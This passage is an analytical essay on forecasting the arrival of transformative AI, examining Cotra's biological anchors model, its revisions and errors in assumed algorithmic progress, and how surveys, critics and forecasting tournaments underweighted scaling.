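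Lukas Finnveden tried to avoid the human comparison in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020). He rescaled the benchmark scores of all eight models so that random guessing counted as zero and the best possible score as one, then plotted them against each model's loss. Taken together, GPT-3's scores were roughly on the trend set by the smaller models. Finnveden extended the trend lines and used the scaling laws to convert loss into compute. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and he thought it more likely than not that five or six would be enough.

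Finnveden's analysis was the first serious attempt to connect loss to abilities, and it showed that abilities were somewhat predictable from loss when averaged over many tests. The averaging hid cases like addition, where a line fitted to the smaller models' scores would have been far off for larger ones. Finnveden had already seen GPT-3's scores when he chose his method, so the good fit was not a successful prediction. His estimate and Branwen's were within about an order of magnitude of each other, but both relied on the same scaling law and would both be wrong if it stopped holding. Finnveden's targets were tests of trivia, reading and common sense, so anyone using his figures for R had to judge separately how much real work a model with perfect scores could do.

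## How the biological anchors model priced the change

Cotra dated her draft report July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. She worked at Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation probably had most of the money in AI safety and wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. Amodei and Christiano, who had both expected scaling to work, advised her, but she wrote that the conclusions were her own.

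She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would transform the world, by which she meant raise economic growth from about 3 percent a year to roughly 30. She thought it about 90 percent likely that the methods of 2020 could produce such a model given enough compute and data. In the arrival equation, then, R was probably finite without any new idea, a possibility few earlier forecasters had allowed for. Yet her median date was 2050, only about a decade earlier than the 2061 date from the 2016 expert survey.

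### From a brain to a training run

Cotra, like Moravec, started from the computing speed of the brain. Her central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure from 1998. She multiplied this by ten because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. The result was a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second (three or four words, in the case of text).

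Cotra then estimated the cost of training such a model. For most of her anchors she used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The term K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, with K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. Existing networks suggested that a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. For that model, K × P^α comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

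H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point, meaning the experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives this feedback almost at once, while learning to run a company might take months to show whether a decision was good. With a horizon of one second, the central values give a training run of 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 20 million times GPT-3's. A horizon of one year multiplies that by another 30 million.

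Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered anything from a second to several years plausible. Her case for a long horizon began with the fact that people learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks need. A transformative model would have to learn on the job about as quickly as a person, and she doubted that researchers could design a training method that efficient by hand. They would have to train the model to be good at learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Natural selection did something similar for animals, and each test of whether one animal learned better than another took roughly a generation. So each data point might have to last months or years.

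There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People could reward a model straight away for decisions they expected to turn out well, or train it on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some skills, such as addition, might carry over from short problems to long ones. Cotra reported that several researchers found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the cost of training. This view is close to Branwen's argument for the strong scaling hypothesis.

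### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three bands, added three other ways of estimating R from biology, and gave each of the six a probability.

| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median R in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised a thousandfold or more | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
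| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | No figure | 10% |

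The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements have 35 percent of the weight, so the median falls close to the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This is eleven orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training compute. The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

Of the anchors, the lifetime anchor most resembles how a person learns. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the estimate about a thousandfold, partly because human-made devices usually take far more resources to build than their natural counterparts, and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge that a network has to learn.

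For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since early nervous systems appeared by the about 10²⁵ FLOP that all living animals together performed in an average second. Most of that computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms that number around 10²¹.

Some of these distributions included compute requirements that companies could already afford. Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. She also reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. She reasoned that AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million, so if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy, some rich company would probably have done it already, or would at least be making a great deal of money from a weaker version. The adjustment removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability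 and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's.

This argument is good evidence against requirements near 10²³. It is much weaker near 10²⁶, because it depends on companies having recognised the opportunity. Before GPT-3, most had no reason to think a hundred-million-dollar text predictor would be worth building. Cotra's sliding scale partly allowed for this.

She reserved the last 10 percent of probability for computing requirements above every anchor, and assumed that in those cases transformative AI would not arrive this century. She could see how someone might defend putting this at 25 percent, but not 50. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than the world's animals perform in a second. If training networks were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have had the abilities of a very primitive jellyfish, but it played StarCraft better than nearly all people.

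### What GPT-3 contributed

Cotra used GPT-3 mainly as evidence of how much scale had not yet achieved. Its training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra treated this as evidence against the lifetime anchor.

In a footnote on in-context learning, she wrote that GPT-3's results were impressive, but that the tasks were ones people already know how to do from a description and can finish in under a minute. She did not think GPT-3 had shown that it could learn something new over several minutes, such as how to play an unfamiliar video game. This resembles the view that examples in a prompt mostly clarify the request.

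But she did not conclude from the absence of such learning that networks were incapable of it. She estimated the cost of training a model to pick up new video games as fast as a person does. If the model needs a brain between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and each data point is an hour of play, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody would have paid that for a model that plays games, so she could infer little from its absence about whether scaling works.

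The same test did count against the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and if that number of parameters had been enough, the video game model would have cost only two or three million dollars. Several groups had tried to build models that learn this way, and at that price one of them should have succeeded.

GPT-3 supported the general approach but did little to lower the compute requirement. Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20 percent, although GPT-3 had learned translation, trivia and arithmetic from data points one token long. Someone more impressed by this could have used her formula and given that anchor 60 percent.

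### From the requirement to 2050

To turn R into a date, Cotra had to forecast what developers could afford. Epoch AI explains that she expected spending to grow very quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years and eventually level off. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her other inputs, including a $1 billion training run by 2025 and algorithms that halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years.

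The model's estimated probability of transformative AI was about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too pessimistic about the far future, because researchers would eventually find other routes.

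Her forecast varied widely with the inputs she chose, which the 2050 figure alone does not show. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the probability for 2036 was 2 percent with her conservative inputs, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with her aggressive ones. With the conservative inputs, the median was 2090.

### The revision to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because of hardware. According to Hadshar's summary, a newer Nvidia chip was two to three times as powerful as the one in the original calculation, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together, these changes gave about six to fourteen times more compute per dollar. Cotra also now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely, which favoured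 a later date.

Other reasons concerned the requirement itself. Cotra had come to think that a model might not need meta-learning, which made short horizons more plausible. She also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and added a separate anchor for large GPT-style models. In effect, two years after GPT-3, she revised R in the direction GPT-3 had already suggested.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted her describing these changes as "updates made from thinking about things more and talking about them with people", more than from events. The commenter also noted that none of the changes simply raised the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the input that most needed raising.

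### Which input was wrong

By early 2026, most people who published AI timelines expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten went back to Cotra's report that February to find out why its forecast date looked about twenty years too late. He used figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 for a report card on Davidson's model, which shared most of Cotra's assumptions about growth. The table shows how much each input grows in a year.

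| Input | Cotra's yearly multiple | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Length of the training run | Not separate | 1.5 |
| Physical compute (product of the above) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year, when it actually improved 10.7-fold. The 3.6 seems to be a mistake, since it is the later figure for growth in physical compute alone. Cotra's three inputs multiply to about 2.4, so the forecast was further off than his article suggests. Effective compute takes two years and eight months to grow tenfold at 2.4-fold a year, but less than one year at 10.7-fold.

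The table's comparison is also a little unfair to Cotra on physical compute, because her 1.4 and 1.3 are the rates she expected after 2025, while the later data mostly describe the years before. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. At about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, with the price halving every two and a half years, that would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ that year, so her estimate of total compute was nearly right, although she was probably too high on dollars and too low on compute per dollar.

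The row for the length of training runs is missing partly because Cotra's figures and the later ones measure spending differently. Cotra counted the cost of renting hardware, which already doubles when a run lasts twice as long. The later figures cover money spent on chips, and a developer who has bought chips can use them for longer without buying more.

A simplified version of her model shows how much each error matters. It keeps R at 3 × 10³⁴, starts from the physical compute of 2025, and leaves out her limits on spending and prices. Effective compute is measured in FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

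| What changes | Effective compute in 2025 | Yearly growth afterwards | First year above R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 | 2045 |
| Physical compute only | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 | 2036 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.5 | 2033 |
| Both | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by twelve years, which supports Alexander's claim that one better number would have made the forecast very close to current ones. Correcting physical compute alone moves it by nine years, so expecting growth to slow after 2025 was also a serious error if the faster growth continues. It has continued so far, according to Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, which runs to November 2026.

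### Why the image study gave too slow a rate

Cotra acknowledged, in a passage that Alexander reprints, that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was the study by Hernandez and Brown, the only recent attempt she knew of to measure such progress in neural networks.

In Hernandez and Brown's data on image classifiers, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. They also cited commercial software for scheduling and similar optimisation problems, where the time needed to solve a problem on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. An older survey of six fields, which Christiano summarised for Cotra, gave halving times between 13 and 36 months.

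She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three and a half years. All these studies measured narrow tasks with clear scores, which many researchers had been trying to improve directly. No transformative model existed to practise on, and progress towards one might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

The adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a third of the difference between her 1.3 and the later 3.0. The other two-thirds is the gap between the image study's 1.7 and 3.0. With 1.7, the simplified model reaches R in 2039 instead of 2045, so even a forecaster who trusted the study completely would have predicted too late a date.

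The study's problem was its fixed target. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach. Researchers had stopped trying to reach it with less compute and wanted networks that could do what AlexNet could not. Alexander cites later research showing that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where people have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard ones, where they have not. Methods that help mainly at large scale, such as those Forethought describes, would also hardly show up in a test that only requires matching the performance of a small 2012 network.

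Later estimates for language models are fairly consistent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, with halving times of about six to eight months. One comes from Epoch AI's comparison of models, one from falling prices, and one from Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Some of these gains may have come from better training data.

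At least one critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, noticed the weakness early. Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that Cotra's result depended almost entirely on Moore's law continuing. But nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that Cotra had taken her forecast of algorithmic progress from one paper about image classifiers, which was a reason to trust her dates even less. Alexander concedes that this point turned out to matter more than the main one.

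### How the recalculation reached 2030

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's framework with a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research on chips and algorithms and so speed up their own improvement. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's model also started with slow growth in effective compute, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

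Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which together moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. He put in Epoch AI's growth rates, which alone brought the date forward to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured at 2022 efficiency, which alone would have given 2032. Alexander's report attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates.

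Crox derived the lower requirement from existing systems. He estimated that the best models of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had guessed that going from 1 percent to 100 percent would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute, which puts full automation a little over five orders of magnitude above the 2024 models. The 2.5 percent figure is a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 percent defensible.

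In Davidson's model, the lower requirement made slightly more difference than the faster growth, so the 2030 date doesn't come purely from correcting algorithmic progress. The simplified version of Cotra's model reaches 2031 without any change in R, but only because her median requirement was already lower than Davidson's.

### Whether the anchors meant anything

Yudkowsky had criticised the method in 2021, before anyone knew how accurate its inputs would prove. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky doubted that the anchors had much to do with how much compute AGI would need. He also expected methods to change too much for the change to be treated as a multiplier on compute. A person in 1900 could not have built a working aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the day, but by 1920 aeroplanes were common. Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI,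 researchers would probably find better ones before then.

Yudkowsky also used the breakthrough assumption, but as a reason to expect AI sooner. Most forecasters who were waiting for new ideas had expected the lack of them to delay AI. Yudkowsky thought AI could come through either scaling or new ideas, so its date would depend on whichever was faster.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Cotra's team at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions she had not made. She had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by training one giant model with 2020 methods, or that her compute estimates settled the date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful. Epoch AI calls the idea a "soft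 upper bound" because training one enormous model is an unusually crude method, and a better one would bring the date forward.

Karnofsky's reply answers the point about new methods, but it makes the forecast less informative. If 2050 is roughly the latest plausible date, a reader's own median should be earlier, and the anchors don't show how much earlier. Cotra also gave 2050 as her overall median, so readers who treated it as a median read her correctly.

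Alexander defended the model in 2026 by arguing that the predicted change of methods had not happened. He said AI had improved since 2020 through more compute and efficiency gains that researchers could measure in the same units. He granted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, but attributed this to deep learning advancing faster than Cotra expected. In 2024 developers had introduced models that reason at length before answering, which Alexander considered too small a departure from the trend to count. Critics replied that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it let developers get more capability without a proportionally larger training run.

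Alexander and his critics disagreed more sharply about the anchors themselves. Alexander pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so the most sensible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, gives almost the same date on its own. His critics answered that averaging estimates removes random error only if each estimate has some connection to the truth. The number of nematodes alive in the distant past has no obvious connection to the compute needed to train a network, so cancelling an anchor based on it against another doubtful one doesn't make the middle anchor right.

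The evolution anchor is easier to defend as an upper limit than as an estimate. Evolution produced human intelligence without any pressure to save computation, so it would be surprising if engineers needed much more than it used. Cotra used the anchor as a limit when she put the chance of a higher requirement at 10 percent. But she also used it as an estimate, giving another 10 percent to the possibility that the requirement was around that level.

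Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reprints a more specific criticism by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She put the gap at about two and a half orders of magnitude, give or take one. But hardly any of those comparisons involved machine learning, so they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

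This matters because R is supposed to be the compute required with the methods of 2020. Even at Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, the methods of 2000 would have needed about 190 times as much. At the later rate of 3.0, the difference would be more than a billionfold. If an estimate comes out the same for either year, a forecaster can't use it to decide when to start counting the improvements. In her final numbers, Cotra set the model's speed only one order of magnitude above the brain's, but a faster model also has more parameters and needs more data, so this raises the training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

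The objection applies to only part of the calculation. Cotra took the ratio of computation to parameters from the networks of her time and fitted the amount of data to existing models. These inputs would have been different in 2000. Still, Alexander thought the point interesting enough to ask his readers whether everyone had missed it.

Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubted this because only one suitable study existed when she chose her rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be wrong. The commenter replied that the 2022 revision had found about five other ways to shorten the timeline. Her motives can't be inferred from the numbers, but the reply shows that her framework could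 have produced an earlier date without new data on algorithms.

### The requirement or the rate

The clearest error in Cotra's report is its rate of algorithmic progress, A(t), which later measurements directly contradict. Her mapping from compute to capability cannot be tested as directly, because nobody will know R until someone builds a transformative model. In the simplified calculation, effective compute in 2025 was about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above the median of the lifetime anchor, weighted at 5 percent, but a hundred times below the median of the short-horizon anchor.

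Cotra's H is the length of experience in one training example. Under the short-horizon anchor, training on short examples is enough for a model to do long tasks as well. Alexander considers this anchor already refuted, because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and has still not transformed the economy, but he confuses H with the length of the tasks a model can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token and can now work for hours are, if anything, evidence for the anchor, though the evidence is mixed because developers have also trained recent models on longer tasks.

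If short horizons turn out to be enough, Cotra will also have overestimated R, because she gave too little weight to GPT-3's kind of learning. With her slow growth rates, lowering R from 3 × 10³⁴ to 10³¹ FLOP would have moved the simplified date from 2045 to 2036. With the later growth rates, it moves the date only from 2031 to 2027. At those rates, even the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸ FLOP gives a date of 2034, if developers can sustain them for that long.

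## Why mainstream ranges gave scaling little weight

Cotra put a quarter of her probability on the two anchors with the lowest compute requirements. Most AI researchers and professional forecasters seem to have been more doubtful than she was, before GPT-3 and for years afterwards. At least six reasons could explain this. Several could be true at once, and some were good reasons at the time.

### Hardware forecasts had failed before

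In 1976 Moravec expected computers to match the human brain within about ten years. Anyone who remembered that prediction had reason to be wary of later forecasts based on computing power. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen recalls that in 2004 the case for scaling "smacked of numerology", because nobody then had a general algorithm that improved from more compute alone.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, reports that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much (AAAI, 2025). Researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many people in machine learning stopped calling their work artificial intelligence. Philosophers such as Bostrom did the speculating instead. So the people who knew most about neural networks had a professional reason not to publish bold forecasts about them.

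But past failures don't explain why people distrusted compute in particular. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of programs that reason with symbols, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. His failure should have made people equally wary of forecasts that relied on new ideas. Moravec was also wrong partly because computers improved much more slowly than he had expected, so by 1986 no one had tested whether enough computing power would work.

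### Nobody knew the exchange rate

Even a forecaster who trusted the hardware trends could not tell how much general ability a given number of FLOP would produce. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways that more compute might have failed to produce it. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. A network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think, or might need to be a hundred orders of magnitude larger. Computer scientists already knew of methods that would solve almost any problem on an impossibly large computer, so it was not very impressive that text prediction would also work in the limit.

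This kind of ignorance can produce a low weight on scaling, but only with a further assumption about how large the requirement R could be. Suppose a forecaster in 2019 spreads her belief about R evenly over the hundred orders of magnitude above 10²³ FLOP. If developers can add ten orders of magnitude in the next few decades, they have a 10 percent chance of reaching R. If she instead takes Cotra's figure for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, as an upper limit, the chance is 56 percent.

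So a forecaster who simply didn't know how much scaling a given capability would require should have given scaling a substantial chance, unless she also thought the amount might be astronomically high or infinite. Many researchers did think so, and some gave detailed arguments.

### The critics of GPT-2 and GPT-3

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most fundamental argument in a July 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it can take one speaker's place. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

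Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In the arrival equation, their conclusion makes R infinite for understanding through text alone, so no amount of compute is enough.

They also made a testable claim. After GPT-2 gave wrong answers when asked to complete "Three plus five equals", they argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3's scores on two-digit sums had already disproved this when the paper came out. The larger argument is harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that a correct answer does not show understanding. But forecasters do not need to settle whether a system understands in order to predict what it will be able to do.

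The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had also tested GPT-2, with questions a small child could answer. In one, somebody added a trophy to two already on a table, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar tests of GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, a person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing, and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person is now dead. Marcus and Davis argued that more data made the language more fluent but did not make the system trustworthy.

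GPT-3's critics were right that it was unreliable, but they tested only one size of model, so their results could not show whether scale would fix the errors. OpenAI had trained eight sizes. If all eight had failed a test equally badly, that would have been much better evidence against scaling than a list of the largest model's mistakes.

Other researchers expected returns to diminish until further scaling was too expensive. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares this with genetics, where early studies linking genes to complex traits found very little. Experts took the enormous samples such studies would need as proof that the method had failed, while a few people correctly calculated when samples would become that large. The comparison shows that a huge requirement can sometimes be met, although Branwen chose a case where persistence succeeded.

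### Careers and budgets

Training an existing network at ten times the size costs a lot of money and produces no new method to publish. A university group could not have afforded GPT-3's training run. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes researchers who thought a run a hundred times larger was absurd and wanted the field to concentrate on work that people could do cheaply. If few people can run an experiment and fewer would gain by it, the hypothesis stays untested, and people can easily take the lack of tests as a sign that it is unlikely.

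The richest laboratories could afford large training runs, so money doesn't explain their behaviour. DeepMind's Go program had already needed a run similar in size to GPT-3's, and Google could have paid for many more. Branwen thought these laboratories lacked conviction. As evidence, he noted that 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had announced a model of the same type with more than 17 billion parameters. But five months is a short time to plan, run and publish such a project. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, around the end of 2020 and announced it a year later, so the lack of announcements was partly due to a delay in publication.

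### What believers said in private

Some people who took scaling seriously kept it to themselves. One person recalled in 2025 attending a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely on AI or regarded as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but asked the audience not to repeat this. They feared outsiders would conclude that AI was worth getting into, rather than that it was dangerous. This is a single recollection with no names attached.

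Another participant in the same discussion remembered that in 2017 a couple of leading machine learning researchers concerned with safety had argued for expecting AGI within about five years, largely because of scaling. They convinced some colleagues that the matter was urgent. But AGI had not arrived by 2022, so publishing the argument with that date might have damaged the case for scaling.

The idea was also public by 2016, when Karnofsky wrote in an account of Open Philanthropy's views on advanced AI that a few broadly applicable methods might lead to rapid progress on a very wide variety of intellectual tasks. He connected this with the intuition that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms. He named the technical advisers he had talked to most, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, but warned that they were friends of his, fairly junior, and not a representative sample of researchers.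 That warning gave readers a good reason to discount the idea.

### Dates that travelled without their reasons

People who quoted the expert surveys from before 2020 passed on dates without the reasoning behind them. For example, a 2017 report on risks to humanity, written for Finland's foreign ministry, repeated Müller and Bostrom's finding of even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. An official reading it in 2020 could not have worked out whether GPT-3 should change that date.

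This explains why any doubts were hard to see, but it doesn't show whether the respondents had them. Somebody had to ask them about scaling directly to find out.

### A direct question in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models belong to. In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3, 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main conferences said whether they agreed with each statement on a list and guessed how many colleagues would agree.

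Only 17 percent of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents had guessed that 47 percent would agree, the largest gap between guess and result in the survey. Seventy-two percent thought the field focused too much on scale, while respondents had guessed 58 percent.

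The statement is so strong that a respondent who could think of a single important problem that scaling would not solve, such as translating a language with hardly any written text, had to disagree. The researchers also told people to choose a side even if they leaned only slightly, so somebody who gave the statement a 40 percent chance would count as disagreeing. Although only 17 percent agreed, the average probability respondents gave the statement could therefore have been well above 17 percent.

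Respondents were more favourable to scale in other answers. Fifty-seven percent said that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, which suggests that many held something like the weak scaling hypothesis. Fifty-one percent thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and compute. So at least about a third of respondents rejected Bender and Koller's conclusion but still doubted that scaling would be enough.

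About half of the researchers Michael and colleagues surveyed thought that solving some important problems would require representations of language based on linguistic theory, and about half said the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. These respondents had a specific idea of what was missing. The results surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most cited systems of the time used almost nothing from recent linguistics.

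The sample covered only about 5 percent of eligible researchers, and Americans and probably Twitter users were overrepresented. The statement also concerned language problems rather than general intelligence. Even so, the sampling bias would have to be very large for a true majority to appear as 17 percent.

### Forecasters with money at stake

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley and one of the advisers Karnofsky had named, commissioned forecasts from people who, unlike researchers giving opinions about scaling, were paid for accuracy. The forecasters competed on the platform Hypermind for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on several tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams.

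Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, where the best score in 2021 was 6.9 percent, the forecasters expected 12.7 percent and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50 percent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

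Forecasters were partly unlucky, because Google released Minerva, the mathematics model that set the MATH record, on the day the questions closed. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which had no such limit and still put only about a one-in-four chance on MATH scores being above 50 percent in 2026. Forecasters did overestimate progress on recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system.

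Forecasters could have learned from earlier benchmarks that scores can rise quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because machine learning was so far from being able to solve its problems.

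Some forecasters improved with feedback. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following summer, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both results fell near the middle of his distributions. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range of Hypermind's forecasters.

A larger group made similar mistakes in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The group included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They forecast separately and then tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) lists the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened.

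| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test on long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction count less against the forecasters than four independent errors would, because anyone who underestimated language models in general was bound to be wrong about all four. But the forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology. They greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

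Their forecasts of spending were even further off. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050, doubling only about every eight years. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had already spent about $50 million to train GPT-4 in 2022. Hadshar found it striking that the superforecasters' figures were out of date so soon, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier deadline. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI fell to 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100.

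A forecaster who doubts scaling thus has two reasons to expect AI later. She thinks the requirement R is high, and she expects physical compute C(t) to grow slowly because she doesn't think anyone will pay for enormous models that don't do much. Hadshar's calculation shows only the second effect, since it kept Cotra's distribution for R. The superforecasters were more sceptical than its result suggests.

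### The doubts in 2025 and 2026

In the survey for its 2025 report, AAAI asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 76 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and that 60 percent expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and concepts. The survey had 475 respondents, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Van der Weij reports that 67 percent of them worked in universities and 19 percent in companies.

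The respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about, and only 31 percent answered the ones on robots and other AI with a body. People with strong opinions on AGI may therefore have been more likely to answer the question about it. Since 2022, "current approaches" had also come to include models that reason at length before answering, so these respondents were doubting a more capable set of methods than the NLP researchers had.

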